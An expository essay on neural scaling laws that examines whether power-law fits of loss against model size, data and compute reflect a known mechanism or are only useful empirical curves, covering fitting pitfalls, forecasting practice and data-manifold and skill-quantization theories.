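# Neural scaling laws: a fact about a mechanism, or the best smooth fit to the data?

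## What a scaling law states, and three claims that can be made for it

A neural scaling law is an equation that relates a neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training a series of networks at increasing scale, measuring the error of each, and fitting a curve to the results. The curve is usually a power law, in which every tenfold increase in scale cuts the reducible part of the error by the same proportion. Engineers use such curves to decide how large a network to build, and how much data to give it, before training it. The word "law" overstates how fixed the equation is. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that the fitted numbers can change even with how the data were pre-processed. Why the error follows a power law is an open question,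 and researchers disagree about whether it needs an answer.

### The quantities

Most of the evidence comes from language models. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a dataset of 16 billion words of web text, which came to about 23 billion tokens. During training, the model predicts each token in the text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.

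To measure the result, researchers set some text aside before training begins (660 million tokens, in this case). For each token in that text, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The average is the test loss, L, also called the cross-entropy per token. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 50,257 possible tokens would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 3.5 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 3% (a geometric average over the text), and a loss of 2.2 to about 11%.

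Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues count roughly two operations per parameter for each token the model reads, and four more to work out the adjustments, so C is about 6 × N × D. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. "Scale" means whichever of N, D and C someone is increasing.

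### The equation

Write x for scale. The usual scaling law is then

L = E + A·x^(−α)

E is the floor, the loss that the curve approaches but never goes below. The remainder, A·x^(−α), is the excess loss, which shrinks as scale grows. A is the coefficient and α the exponent.

Take L = 2 + 1.5·x^(−0.3). Since 10^(−0.3) is almost exactly one half, each tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss.

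| Scale x | Excess loss | Test loss | Log-log slope of excess loss, from the row above | Log-log slope of test loss, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.50 | | |
| 10 | 0.75 | 2.75 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 2.38 | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 2.19 | −0.30 | −0.04 |

Nine extra units of scale bought the first improvement of 0.75. The last improvement, of 0.19, cost nine hundred.

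The form is older than the language models that made it famous. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), at AT&T Bell Laboratories, modelled the test error of classifiers in *Learning Curves* as a constant plus a power of the training-set size. They were deciding whether to train a new network for reading handwritten digits on all 60,000 examples, which would take three weeks. They fitted the curve on runs of up to 12,000 examples and forecast that the new network would have less than half the error of the older one. They then did the full training, and the result agreed well with the forecast. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, used about fifty years of processor time at Baidu and found power laws in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Kaplan and colleagues, at OpenAI, fitted separate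 power laws in parameters, tokens and compute for the transformer, the type of network behind present language models. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, fitted parameters and tokens together in 2022 and concluded that many large models of the day had been trained on too few tokens for their size.

The exponent matters most to anyone planning ahead, because it determines how much scale must increase for a given improvement. To halve the excess loss, scale must grow 2 times if the exponent is 1, 4 times if it is 0.5, 10 times if it is 0.3, about 1,000 times if it is 0.1, and about a million times if it is 0.05. Hestness and colleagues measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 for error against data, whereas most of the theory they surveyed predicted 0.5 or 1.

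The coefficient sets the height of the excess-loss curve but does not affect its rate of decline. Unlike the exponent, it depends on the units of x. Lowering the coefficient is still useful in practice. In the example, halving it from 1.5 to 0.75 reduces excess loss as much as a tenfold increase in scale would. Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures lowered the coefficient but did not appear to change the exponent.

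The floor exists because text is not fully predictable. Even a perfect model of English could not reliably predict which of several reasonable words a writer chose. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) split cross-entropy into the entropy of the data, which no model can reduce, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the true ones. They interpret the floor as the entropy and the excess loss as the divergence. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would match the true probabilities exactly. The floor also depends on context length. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats the best possible loss as a function of how many preceding tokens the model can use, so a model confined to short passages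 has a higher floor than one that can use whole pages.

A fitted floor may also contain something other than the entropy of the data. The joint equation of Hoffmann and colleagues, which *Fast and Simplex* (2025) adopts, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

If N is fixed and only the data increases, the loss levels off at E + A/N^α, which includes the penalty for having a small model. Someone who looked only at that curve might mistake the floor for a property of language. Henighan and colleagues could check their floors by fitting one curve against model size and another against compute. For images of 8 by 8 pixels the two floors nearly matched, at 3.12 and 3.13, but for mathematics problems they were 0.28 and 0.14. For language, the measurements did not yet allow a meaningful estimate. Kaplan and colleagues had left the floor out of their language fits, though they remarked that performance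 "must flatten out eventually".

### The straight line on logarithmic axes

Papers usually plot scaling laws with both axes logarithmic, so that each factor of ten takes up the same distance. Subtract E from both sides of the equation and take logarithms:

log(L − E) = log A − α·log x

This is a straight line with slope −α. The expression for log L does not simplify this way, because the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms. In the table, the slope of the excess loss stays at −0.30, while the slope of the test loss goes from −0.10 to −0.04 as the floor makes up more of the total.

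Ignoring the floor can cause a large error. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to the four test losses in the table on logarithmic axes. The line has a slope of about −0.07, so the analyst reports an exponent less than a quarter of the true one. Worse, the line drops below the floor of 2 at a scale of about 2,200, about twice the largest run, beyond which it forecasts losses that no model could reach. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found a milder form of this error in published work, where leaving out the floor can shrink the estimated exponent by more than half.

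Plotting the excess loss instead requires a value for the floor, E, which can't be observed directly and has to be estimated in the same fit. Cortes and colleagues avoided this by using both training and test error. In their model, test error falls towards the floor at the same rate as training error rises towards it, so the floor is the average of the two. The method needs a gap between training and test error, and a language model trained on each token only once has hardly any. For such models, a change in the fitted floor can be largely offset by a change in the exponent.

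### A relation between quantities, and a distribution

"Power law" has two meanings, and several arguments about scaling switch between them. A scaling law is a function that gives the loss at a chosen scale. A power-law probability distribution describes how often things of different sizes occur in a collection. Word frequencies are the standard example. By Zipf's law, the tenth most common word in a text appears roughly a tenth as often as the most common one. City populations follow a similar pattern, with a few very large cities and many small towns.

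The evidence also differs in kind. Word frequencies come from counting the words in a corpus, which may contain billions. Each point on a scaling curve is a separate training run, at a scale that somebody chose and paid for. Other researchers recovered 245 such points from the work of Hoffmann and colleagues, which is a lot for this field.

A power-law distribution in the data can produce a power law in the loss, given an extra premise about how models learn. Suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills, that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and that larger models master the skills in order of frequency. A model that has mastered the first n skills still fails on the rest, whose combined frequency shrinks roughly as n^(−a), so the loss follows a power law too. This argument depends on the order of learning, however, and the loss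 can follow a power law even when the data do not. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on random walks, which were sequences of points on a randomly wired network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, with each step going to a random neighbour. These data contain no power law of any kind, yet the excess loss still followed one. So Zipf's law in a corpus does not, on its own, explain the loss curve of a model trained on that corpus.

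### Three claims

Someone who writes that the loss follows a power law may be making any of three claims, and people often cite evidence for a weaker claim to support a stronger one.

The weakest claim is that the curve passes close to the measurements. This requires the residuals (the gaps between the curve and the data points) to be small and show no pattern. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, advises looking at the residuals before the exponent, since a systematic pattern suggests that the equation has missed something. The test is fairly easy to pass because the equation has three adjustable numbers and the data decline smoothly. Other smooth curves might fit equally well.

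A stronger claim is that the power law fits better than other curves, including at scales held out of the fit. Testing this requires fitting the alternatives to the same runs and comparing the errors. Barkeshli and colleagues made this comparison with an exponential curve, for two-layer transformers on ordinary web text. The exponential's mean squared error was about 11 times the power law's for scaling with parameters, and about 53 times for scaling with data. This is good evidence against an exponential, but much weaker evidence against curves that resemble a power law more closely, such as one whose exponent drifts slowly with scale.

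Every test loss is measured on held-out text, but that doesn't show whether the curve can forecast the loss of a larger model. Holding out runs at random doesn't help much either. Barkeshli and colleagues held out a random fifth of the runs in the Hoffmann data, and a small neural network fitted to the rest predicted them with a little over half the squared error of the joint equation above. But most runs held out this way have neighbours of similar size among the rest, so a model can do well on the test by interpolating. A planner needs to hold out the largest runs, as in the 1993 digit-recognition forecast, which extended five times beyond its data.

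The strongest claim is that a known mechanism produces the curve. Such a mechanism must let us derive the power law and its exponent from features that can be measured separately, and predict when they would change. In Zhao's simple example, a task consists of many patterns of decreasing importance. The error left after learning m of them shrinks as m^(−r), and the number learned grows with the amount of data n as n^γ, so the excess loss shrinks as n^(−rγ). To test this, one would measure r and γ without looking at the loss curve and compare their product with the fitted exponent. Then one would alter the data to change r and check whether the fitted exponent changes as predicted. Zhao offers the example as a possible mechanism, not a theorem about language models, and adds that a fitted power law "does not identify the mechanism by itself".

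The claims can also fail together. Lavie and colleagues report a leading hypothesis that scaling laws reflect the statistical structure of the data. They also allow that the functional form may be an artefact of overly constrained fits. If it is, a theory that derived a power law exactly would explain a curve that the data don't follow.

Knowing the mechanism behind a scaling law could help someone decide whether to trust its forecast for a training run a hundred times larger than any before. In the worked example, the largest run so far is at x = 1,000, with a loss of 2.19, and the equation gives 2.05 at x = 100,000. The forecast is the same whichever claim one believes. A good fit alone gives little reason to prefer it to the forecast of another curve that fits equally well. A record of successful forecasts on held-out scales gives an inductive reason, since the curve has held so far under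 the conditions of the earlier runs. Zhao lists ways those conditions can lapse, including running out of high-quality text, changing the context length, and hitting hardware limits on memory bandwidth. If none of the earlier runs met these problems, the planner cannot learn from them which ones matter.

Knowing the mechanism could help a planner judge which changes to the larger run might alter the exponent. If the exponent comes from the statistics of the text, a planner who has to use a different mix of sources for the larger run should measure those statistics again and expect the exponent to change. If it comes from how the network stores what it has learned, a change of architecture is the greater worry. Barkeshli and colleagues also note that knowing what sets the exponents might show how far they can be raised. In the example, raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.4, with everything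 else unchanged, would bring the loss to 2.05 at a scale of about 5,600 instead of 100,000.

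## The view that the power law is a useful fit and needs no known mechanism

On the pragmatic view, someone planning a training run may use a well-tested curve without knowing why it has its shape. Few researchers defend this view explicitly, but many follow it in practice. Hestness and colleagues found power laws in every field they tested, "but with exponents that must be predicted empirically". Kaplan and colleagues proposed an equation for the joint effect of parameters and data, and called its good fit "the most important justification" for it. Both groups also wanted a theory, but they recommended using the equations as they stood in the meantime.

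### What Hestness and Kaplan measured

Hestness and colleagues cut each training set into subsets that about doubled in size at each step, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each subset, they searched for the model size with the lowest validation error. Their curves therefore describe the best model at each data size, which changes the exponent substantially. In German-to-English translation, two models of fixed size gave exponents of 0.36 and 0.30, while the best-model curve gave 0.128.

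| Task | Error measure | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | wrong tokens | 0.128 |
| Language modelling by word | cross-entropy | 0.066 |
| Language modelling by character | cross-entropy | 0.094 |
| Image classification | correct label not ranked first | 0.309 |
| Image classification | correct label not in the top five | 0.488 |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 |

Both image exponents come from the same dataset and the same family of networks, so the exponent depends on the scoring method as well as the data. The power laws also cover a narrower range than the training sets suggest. The image subsets ran from 1 to 800 pictures per class, but the networks did no better than guessing below about 25, so the power law holds over only about one and a half orders of magnitude. Errors on the largest subsets tended to drift above the fitted line, which the group attributed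 to harder optimisation and to models running out of capacity.

Kaplan and colleagues covered a much longer range in language modelling. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, their datasets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and their compute trend covered eight orders of magnitude. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data, and 0.050 for compute split optimally between model size and training. A tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 16%, 20% and 11% respectively. These percentages apply to the whole test loss because the fits had no floor. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

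The line is straight partly because of decisions about what to count. When the group included embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, models of different depths fell on different curves. Without those parameters, nearly all the models fell on one line. One-layer networks produced a lump in the compute curve, so the group dropped them from that fit. A pragmatist would defend both decisions if they improve forecasts, which seems reasonable, but the straight line is still partly a result of the group's search for one.

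Kaplan and colleagues did not pick their joint equation blindly. It reads

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

with four fitted numbers. They wanted a form that a change of vocabulary would merely rescale, that reduced to the separate laws when either N or D became very large, and that could be expanded in whole powers of 1/D. They admitted that the support for the last requirement was much weaker. The equation fitted well except on the smallest dataset, of about 20 million tokens.

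They also wrote that their equations "go beyond mere observation to provide a predictive framework", and that one might see them as analogues of the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. The comparison only partly supports the pragmatist view, because the group also hoped for a "statistical mechanics" beneath the "thermodynamics", meaning a theory that would derive the equations from the behaviour of the parts. It also makes the equations look more universal than they are. The gas constant is the same for every dilute gas, whereas the exponents in the table above differ by a factor of seven. Hooke's law for springs seems a closer analogy, since an engineer has to measure the stiffness of each spring.

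### What practitioners do with the fits

*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure. An analyst chooses a functional form, most often the joint equation of Hoffmann and colleagues, and a measure of misfit. The measure is often the Huber loss on the logarithm of the test loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, so one odd run cannot dominate the fit. An optimiser finds the best parameter values, and the analyst uses the fitted equation to predict the loss at a scale nobody has trained yet, without needing to know the mechanism behind it.

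The most valuable use is splitting a compute budget. Take L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with compute fixed at C = 6ND. A larger model then means fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best model size for a given amount of compute, a 1% increase in parameters would lower the loss by as much as a 1% increase in tokens. Solving for N shows that this size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), regardless of the loss floor. If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens should both grow as the square root of compute.

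Kaplan and colleagues did a similar calculation with training steps in place of tokens. They concluded that a tenfold increase in compute should go into a model about five times larger and only about twice as much data, a split that Hoffmann and colleagues later revised. By Kaplan and colleagues' equations, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. That tolerance offers a pragmatist some reassurance, although the 20% estimate comes from the same fit as the recommended split.

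Researchers also use the curves to compare architectures. Hestness and colleagues found that language models with four layers of LSTM, an older type of network, did about 1.5% worse than those with two, and that as the dataset grew, both improved at the same relative rate. If this holds generally, a trial on a small dataset is enough to choose between designs. But this only works if the curves are parallel, because a design with a higher coefficient and a steeper slope would do worse on a small dataset but better on a large enough one.

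A third use is to detect faulty runs. When the word and character models began to drift from the line, at 10% and 2% of the full dataset, the Baidu group took this as a sign of poor settings. Larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. This is sensible engineering, but it weakens the evidence for the law, because the final agreement is no longer an independent test if researchers retune only the runs that miss the line.

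Rosenfeld (2021) argued in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* that prediction is useful because developers mostly work by trial and error, and each trial is getting more expensive. Predicting the outcome allows "principled design and trade-off reasoning". He also studied the predictability of pruning, which removes connections from a trained network. He then looked for the origins of the laws, so he did not think that prediction made an explanation unnecessary.

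### The argument, and laws that people used before anyone explained them

On the pragmatic view, a planner can use the power law to forecast a larger model's loss without knowing why the law holds. The forecast only requires the law to still hold at the larger scale. The relation between loss and scale has been stable across many models and several orders of magnitude, which is enough to justify using it.

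The claim that forecasting does not require an explanation is hard to dispute. The best-known success of the method is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs. The argument is weaker when it assumes that a fit that has been stable so far will hold beyond the data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends testing that assumption with held-out scales, residuals, and repeated runs from different random seeds. Even if the power law is correct, uncertainty about the exponent makes the forecast less certain with each further factor of ten in scale. The argument therefore supports modest extrapolation, but gets weaker as the forecast extends further beyond the data.

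History offers some support for this view. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists laws that scientists found as empirical regularities and only later understood, including those of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm. Kepler's third law is a power law, in which a planet's orbital period grows as its distance from the sun to the power 3/2. He published it in 1619, and Newton derived it from gravitation in 1687. In 1631, Pierre Gassendi watched Mercury cross the face of the sun on the day Kepler had forecast. Kepler's tables worked even though the mechanism he had in mind, a quasi-magnetic force from the rotating sun, was wrong. Similarly, engineers used Ohm's law of 1827 to design telegraph cables decades before J. J. Thomson identified the electron.

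Simon and colleagues, who are not pragmatists, cite these cases as a reason to expect a theory of deep learning. They say they "still do not know" why the loss follows a power law. The list also includes only regularities that turned out to be meaningful. In 1596 Kepler matched the spacing of the six known planets to five regular solids nested inside one another, and that regularity turned out to mean nothing. We would need to count such failures too in order to learn how far to trust an unexplained fit.

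The philosopher Nancy Cartwright gave a more principled defence of such laws in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983). She distinguished phenomenological laws, which describe what happens in particular kinds of situation, from the fundamental laws that physicists use to explain them. In her view, only the phenomenological laws come close to the truth. Newton's law of gravitation gives the actual force between two bodies only if no other force acts, so it gives the wrong force for two charged bodies. Physicists correct for this by adding further laws and approximations for each case.

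Applied to neural networks, her argument suggests that a curve fitted to one family of transformers on one body of text could be more accurate than a derivation that assumes infinitely wide networks. I find this the best philosophical support available

Cartwright's account of phenomenological laws supports this view only in part. Such laws are accurate because they are tied to particular circumstances, and a model a hundred times larger is a different circumstance. Cartwright also accepted inferences from effects to their causes, so her account does not support the claim that the cause of a regularity is unimportant.

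*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that "in some cases" it may be more precise to call scaling laws "fits". This applies to curves for performance on particular tasks, which can bend or even reverse as models grow, and not to the smoother curves for overall test loss. The paper adds that short-range forecasts, long-range forecasts and comparisons of algorithms call for different standards. It also cites a proposal by Stumpf and Porter that a power law is scientifically useful only if it extrapolates over at least a factor of 100. The task-specific studies the paper reviews had shown accurate extrapolation over a factor of two.

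### How much a straight line shows

Hooke's law has a deflationary explanation. Almost any smooth relation between force and stretch is close to a straight line if the stretch is small enough. The same reasoning applies to scaling curves. Let u be the logarithm (base 10) of scale and f(u) the logarithm of the loss. Near any point u₀,

f(u) ≈ f(u₀) + f′(u₀)·(u − u₀) + ½f″(u₀)·(u − u₀)²

Over a short range the squared term is negligible, which leaves a straight line, the form of a power law with exponent −f′(u₀). So a power law that fits over a short range may show only that the loss declines smoothly, and its exponent may be only the local slope.

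This has caused trouble in other fields. *Wandering in cities* (2015), a thesis on urban scaling, discusses a fitted power law, known as the law of metropolises, that the data could hardly distinguish from Y ln Y over the available range. This is because the slope of Y ln Y on logarithmic axes is 1 + 1/ln Y, which falls only from 1.09 to 1.06 as Y goes from a hundred thousand to ten million. The thesis concludes that one should be wary of interpreting fitted relations without a mechanism. A pragmatist can agree, and say that using a relation doesn't require interpreting it.

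The deflationary argument weakens quickly as the range grows, because the neglected term grows with the square of the range. If the curvature f″ is constant at κ over w factors of ten, the best straight line misses the curve by at most κw²/16. Data that look straight over four factors of ten therefore rule out curvatures sixteen times smaller than data that look equally straight over one.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random seed alters the loss by about 0.02, which is 0.7% of a loss of 3. Suppose an analyst would notice any systematic departure from the power law larger than that. The table gives rough estimates of the largest bend that could still go unnoticed and the error it would cause in a forecast 100 times beyond the range of the data.

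| Factors of ten over which the line looks straight | Largest hidden change in slope | Error in the forecast loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.012 | 5% |
| 6 | 0.008 | 3% |

For comparison, the fitted exponent for parameters was 0.076. Over one factor of ten, the slope could change by more than half of that undetected. Over six, it could change by about a tenth of that. A logarithmic loss, which falls by the same amount with each tenfold increase, would stay within 0.8% of this power law over two factors of ten but would miss it by 7% over six. So local straightness cannot explain the parameter curve. It could still explain the image-classification results, which cover one and a half factors of ten, and to some extent the data curves in general.

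The calculation assumes that the bend is spread evenly. A curve that stays straight across the measured range and bends just beyond it would pass the test however wide that range was. The parameter curve must also bend as the loss nears its floor. A millionfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by a factor of only about 2.9, too little to reveal the floor.

### Where the curve ends

The main objection to the pragmatic view is that a fit alone does not show where it will fail. A mechanism can help predict this. For example, kinetic theory derives Boyle's law by treating gas molecules as points that do not attract one another, so physicists can expect the law to fail once a gas is dense enough for the molecules' size and attraction to matter. Kaplan and colleagues conceded the point about their own equations, writing that without a theory "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances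 they can be trusted".

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" derives one limit from its fits. Under its split of compute between model size and data, training tokens grow so slowly that the data equation lets the loss fall only as about C^(−0.03), while the compute equation predicts a fall as C^(−0.05). Beyond the point where the two lines cross, the compute equation predicts a lower loss than the data equation allows, so at least one of them must fail by then. The paper puts the crossing at about 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7, and warns that the scale could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Comparing two fits can thus show where at least one must fail, even without a known mechanism. But the location of this limit depended on small differences between exponents and on a compute split that later work revised.

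Pragmatists usually reply that one can find where a law stops holding by approaching that point gradually. Engineers learned the limits of Hooke's law by stretching samples until they no longer sprang back. A laboratory can likewise increase scale in modest steps, compare each new run with the forecast, and refit when the residuals begin to show a trend. This works well while each step costs little compared with the spending that depends on it, but badly when the next step is itself the enormous training run that the forecast was meant to justify, or when a company must commit to a data centre several steps ahead.

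A better reply is that the available explanations do not yet predict where the power law stops holding either. According to Simon and colleagues, no framework can reliably predict the exponents from the dataset and architecture across realistic settings. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) adds that some explanations developed for mean squared error are hard to extend to cross-entropy. A theory that cannot predict the exponent is unlikely to predict the scale at which it changes, though it might still identify which changes in data or architecture to watch for. This reply holds only while the explanations fall short, and the most developed of them start from properties of the data that researchers can measure without training a large model.

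## The view that the power law comes from the structure of the data

The leading hypothesis about scaling laws is that measurable properties of the data determine the exponent. One such property is how quickly the correlation between two words fades with the distance between them. If the hypothesis is right, different network designs should have similar exponents when trained on the same data, and changing the data should change the exponent predictably.

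### Dividing a surface into smaller regions

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Natural images occupy very little of that space. If a camera circles a fixed object, every pixel may change between pictures, but one number, the camera's angle, determines them all, so the pictures lie along a curve. Curves, surfaces and their equivalents in more dimensions are called manifolds. A manifold's intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions along it. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network maps its inputs onto a manifold with relatively few dimensions and uses extra parameters to divide that manifold into smaller regions.

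Suppose the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Cut it into small cubes with sides of length s, and let the network fit a separate linear function inside each. The number of small cubes, which stands in for the number of parameters, is

N = s^(−d)

A smooth function differs from its best linear approximation by an amount that shrinks as s², so the mean squared error shrinks as s⁴. Since s = N^(−1/d), the error falls as

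N^(−4/d)

Networks built from ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged) compute functions made of linear pieces. Cross-entropy gives the same exponent, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is also quadratic in small errors. So the theory predicts α ≈ 4/d for the excess loss. With d = 8, halving the width of the linear regions takes 2^8 = 256 times as many parameters and cuts the excess loss 16-fold, so α is 0.5.

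Strictly, 4/d is a lower bound on the exponent, because a function with special structure is easier to fit. For example, if the target is the sum of a function of three variables and a function of six, a network can learn the two separately, and the harder one determines the exponent.

Sharma and Kaplan first tested this on artificial data. They took randomly initialised "teacher" networks whose output depended on 2 to 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They fitted α to the students' losses and estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer. The values of 4/α and d agreed closely. When they replaced the squared error with the error raised to a power p, the exponent changed to about 2p/d, as the theory predicts. When they added the outputs of teachers with three and six inputs, the exponent depended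 only on the larger dimension. For these artificial tasks, the theory therefore meets the strictest standard for a mechanism.

The evidence from real data is thinner. A small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, matched the prediction well, although it overfitted somewhat. The power laws on three other image collections were less clear. For language, Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension above 90 in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, whereas the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had found implies a dimension of about 53. This satisfies the bound, but the bound is weak, because a dimension of 90 guarantees only that tenfold more parameters will cut the loss by at least 10%. The actual cut was 16%. The comparison also mixes two quantities, because the theory concerns the excess loss above a floor and the fit that gave 0.076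 had no floor. Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor and found an exponent of 0.34, which implies a dimension of about 12, much further from the measured value.

The dimension is also hard to measure. The estimator is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions, but beyond that it usually gives too low a value. The estimate also depends on which points are used. For tokens drawn from a single passage of text it was about 7, so a single number may not describe the manifold. Other researchers have assumed the theory and inferred the dimension instead of measuring it. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) infers a dimension of at least about 7.4 for chemical data from a fitted exponent of 0.54. That value may be a useful description, but it can't be used to test the theory because the inference assumes the theory is true.

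The derivation also assumes that the regions are small, which is a problem in high dimensions. If d is 53 and a cube is divided into a billion smaller cubes, each still has sides about two-thirds as long as the original's. A linear approximation may be poor over two-thirds of the range, and the s⁴ rule may not apply. This check is rough because real data do not fill a cube evenly, but it suggests that the derivation is most reliable for data with few dimensions, which is also where the tests succeeded.

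### Four regimes

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended the argument from parameters to data. If D training examples lie on a d-dimensional manifold, the distance from a new example to its nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d). The error of a network that interpolates well between them therefore also falls with an exponent of about 4/d. They called this resolution-limited scaling, because the loss depends on how finely the data or the parameters divide the manifold. It applies when either data or parameters are limited and the other is practically unlimited.

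If one resource is fixed while the other grows, the loss falls towards a plateau, and the gap above the plateau shrinks at a different rate. For example, as a small network is trained on more data, it approaches the network that unlimited data would have produced. Chance differences between training sets contribute an error proportional to 1/D, where D is the amount of data. Bahri and colleagues called this variance-limited scaling. The argument depends only on smoothness, so the exponent is 1 for any data.

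| What increases | What is held fixed | Regime | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Practically unlimited data | Resolution-limited | About 4/d |
| Data | A practically unlimited model | Resolution-limited | About 4/d |
| Data | A small model | Variance-limited | 1 |
| Width of the network | A small dataset | Variance-limited | 1 |

The measured variance-limited exponents were close to 1 across several architectures, datasets and loss functions. In the resolution-limited regime, teacher–student experiments again gave about 4/d, but Bahri and colleagues described the relationship on standard image datasets as "less clear". The successful predictions are therefore mostly for the variance-limited regime, which matters less in practice. As *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* points out, developers have been increasing both data and parameters,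 so neither stays fixed for long. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) disputes the division into regimes. In the linear models it studies, one resource is always the bottleneck and has a resolution-limited exponent, while the others have variance-limited exponents.

The variance-limited result gives a reason for Kaplan and colleagues' requirement that their joint equation have an expansion in whole powers of 1/D. Hoffmann and colleagues' joint equation has no such expansion, because at a fixed model size its data term keeps falling as D^(−β) however large D becomes. If Bahri and colleagues are right, that equation must fail for small models trained on very large amounts of data.

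They also tested how changing the data affected the exponent. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images had a strong effect, but merging the 100 classes of a similar collection, CIFAR-100, into fewer, broader ones had no visible effect. Both results suggest that the input images matter more to the exponent than the labels do. The merging result does not fit easily with Sharma and Kaplan's account, in which the manifold contains only the features that the task requires. A coarser task should require fewer features, which might be expected to lower the manifold's dimension and raise the exponent.

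### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive the power law without a manifold, from the idea that networks learn separate skills in order of frequency. They call the skills quanta, and assume that a network either has a given skill or lacks it. The probability that a random example needs skill k is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

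where ζ(α+1), the Riemann zeta function, is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let the average loss on examples that need a skill be b before the network learns it and a afterwards. When the network has learned the first n skills, its loss is

L_n = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

An integral gives a good approximation to the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k greater than n:

∫ from n to ∞ of k^(−(α+1)) dk = n^(−α)/α

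So the excess loss, L_n − a, is proportional to n^(−α).

If we also assume that each skill occupies the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the exponent for parameters is α. For data, suppose a network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. A dataset of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of skill k, so the last skill learned is the one for which D·p_n = τ. This gives n ∝ D^(1/(α+1)) and an exponent for data of α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the exponent for parameters. The original fit by Hoffmann and colleagues has that order, with 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, but a 2024 re-analysis by Besiroglu and colleagues reverses it, with 0.35 and 0.37.

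Michaud and colleagues first built a task that satisfies their assumptions. It had 500 subtasks, each of which required the network to report whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. Small networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, and the average loss over all of them fell smoothly along a power law. Even on this task, not every exponent matched the theory. The predicted exponent for training steps was 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. Rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than expected, with the time growing as p_k^(−0.81) instead of p_k^(−1), where p_k is the frequency of subtask k. Correcting for this raises the prediction only to about 0.35.

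For language, the group used Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. They tested seven models, and the loss of the six smallest followed a power law in parameters with an exponent of 0.083. The largest did not fit this power law, so they left it out. The exponent implies that skill frequencies fall as k^(−1.083). To check this, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped tokens with similar gradients. A token's gradient records how a small change to each parameter would change the loss on that token. Many of the groups made sense, including one of tokens that continue a numbered sequence.

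The sizes of the groups fell with rank as k^(−1.24), and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in that figure at 0.2 or more. They found this result encouraging, but the test could hardly have failed, because even an uncertainty of 0.2 allows an α between about 0.04 and 0.44, which includes nearly every exponent reported for language models. The method was also inaccurate on the artificial task, where it gave about 1.1 instead of the true value of 1.4.

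They also found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, not just one. This can fit the theory if predicting most tokens takes many skills, but the derivation above assumes one skill per token. The group said their "riskiest assumption" was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and allowed that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

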